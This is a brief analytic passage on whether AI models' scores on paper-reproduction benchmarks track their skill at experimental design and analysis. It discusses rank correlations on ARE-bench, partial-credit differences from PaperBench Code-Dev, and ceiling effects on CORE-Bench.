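ARE-bench provides indirect evidence that different abilities are correlated. Its rankings of seven models on coding and on experimental design have a correlation of 0.75. But seven models is a small sample, and both scores come from the same benchmark and the same judge. Kimi K3 was a clear exception, ranking third on coding, second to last on design and last on writing. Coding within a project is also not quite the same as reproducing a paper.

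Comparisons between separate benchmarks can exaggerate how much a model's abilities differ. Lin and colleagues point out that Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0% on PaperBench Code-Dev, according to its developer, but completed 37.8% of its attempts on ARE-bench. However, Code-Dev gives partial credit, and the model scored 85.5% on ARE-bench when partial credit was counted.

Reproduction scores also become less useful for predicting analytic competence as they approach 100%. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, both at medium reasoning, scored 94.9% on CORE-Bench v1.1, so their scores don't indicate which is the better analyst. On GeneBench-Pro, they scored 2.4% and 5.0%, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

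A proper test would run many models, all in the same scaffold, on reproduction tasks and on problems that leave the method open. The two sets of scores would probably be correlated anyway, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. A more informative question is whether a model that is unusually good at reproduction for its general ability is also unusually good at planning an analysis.
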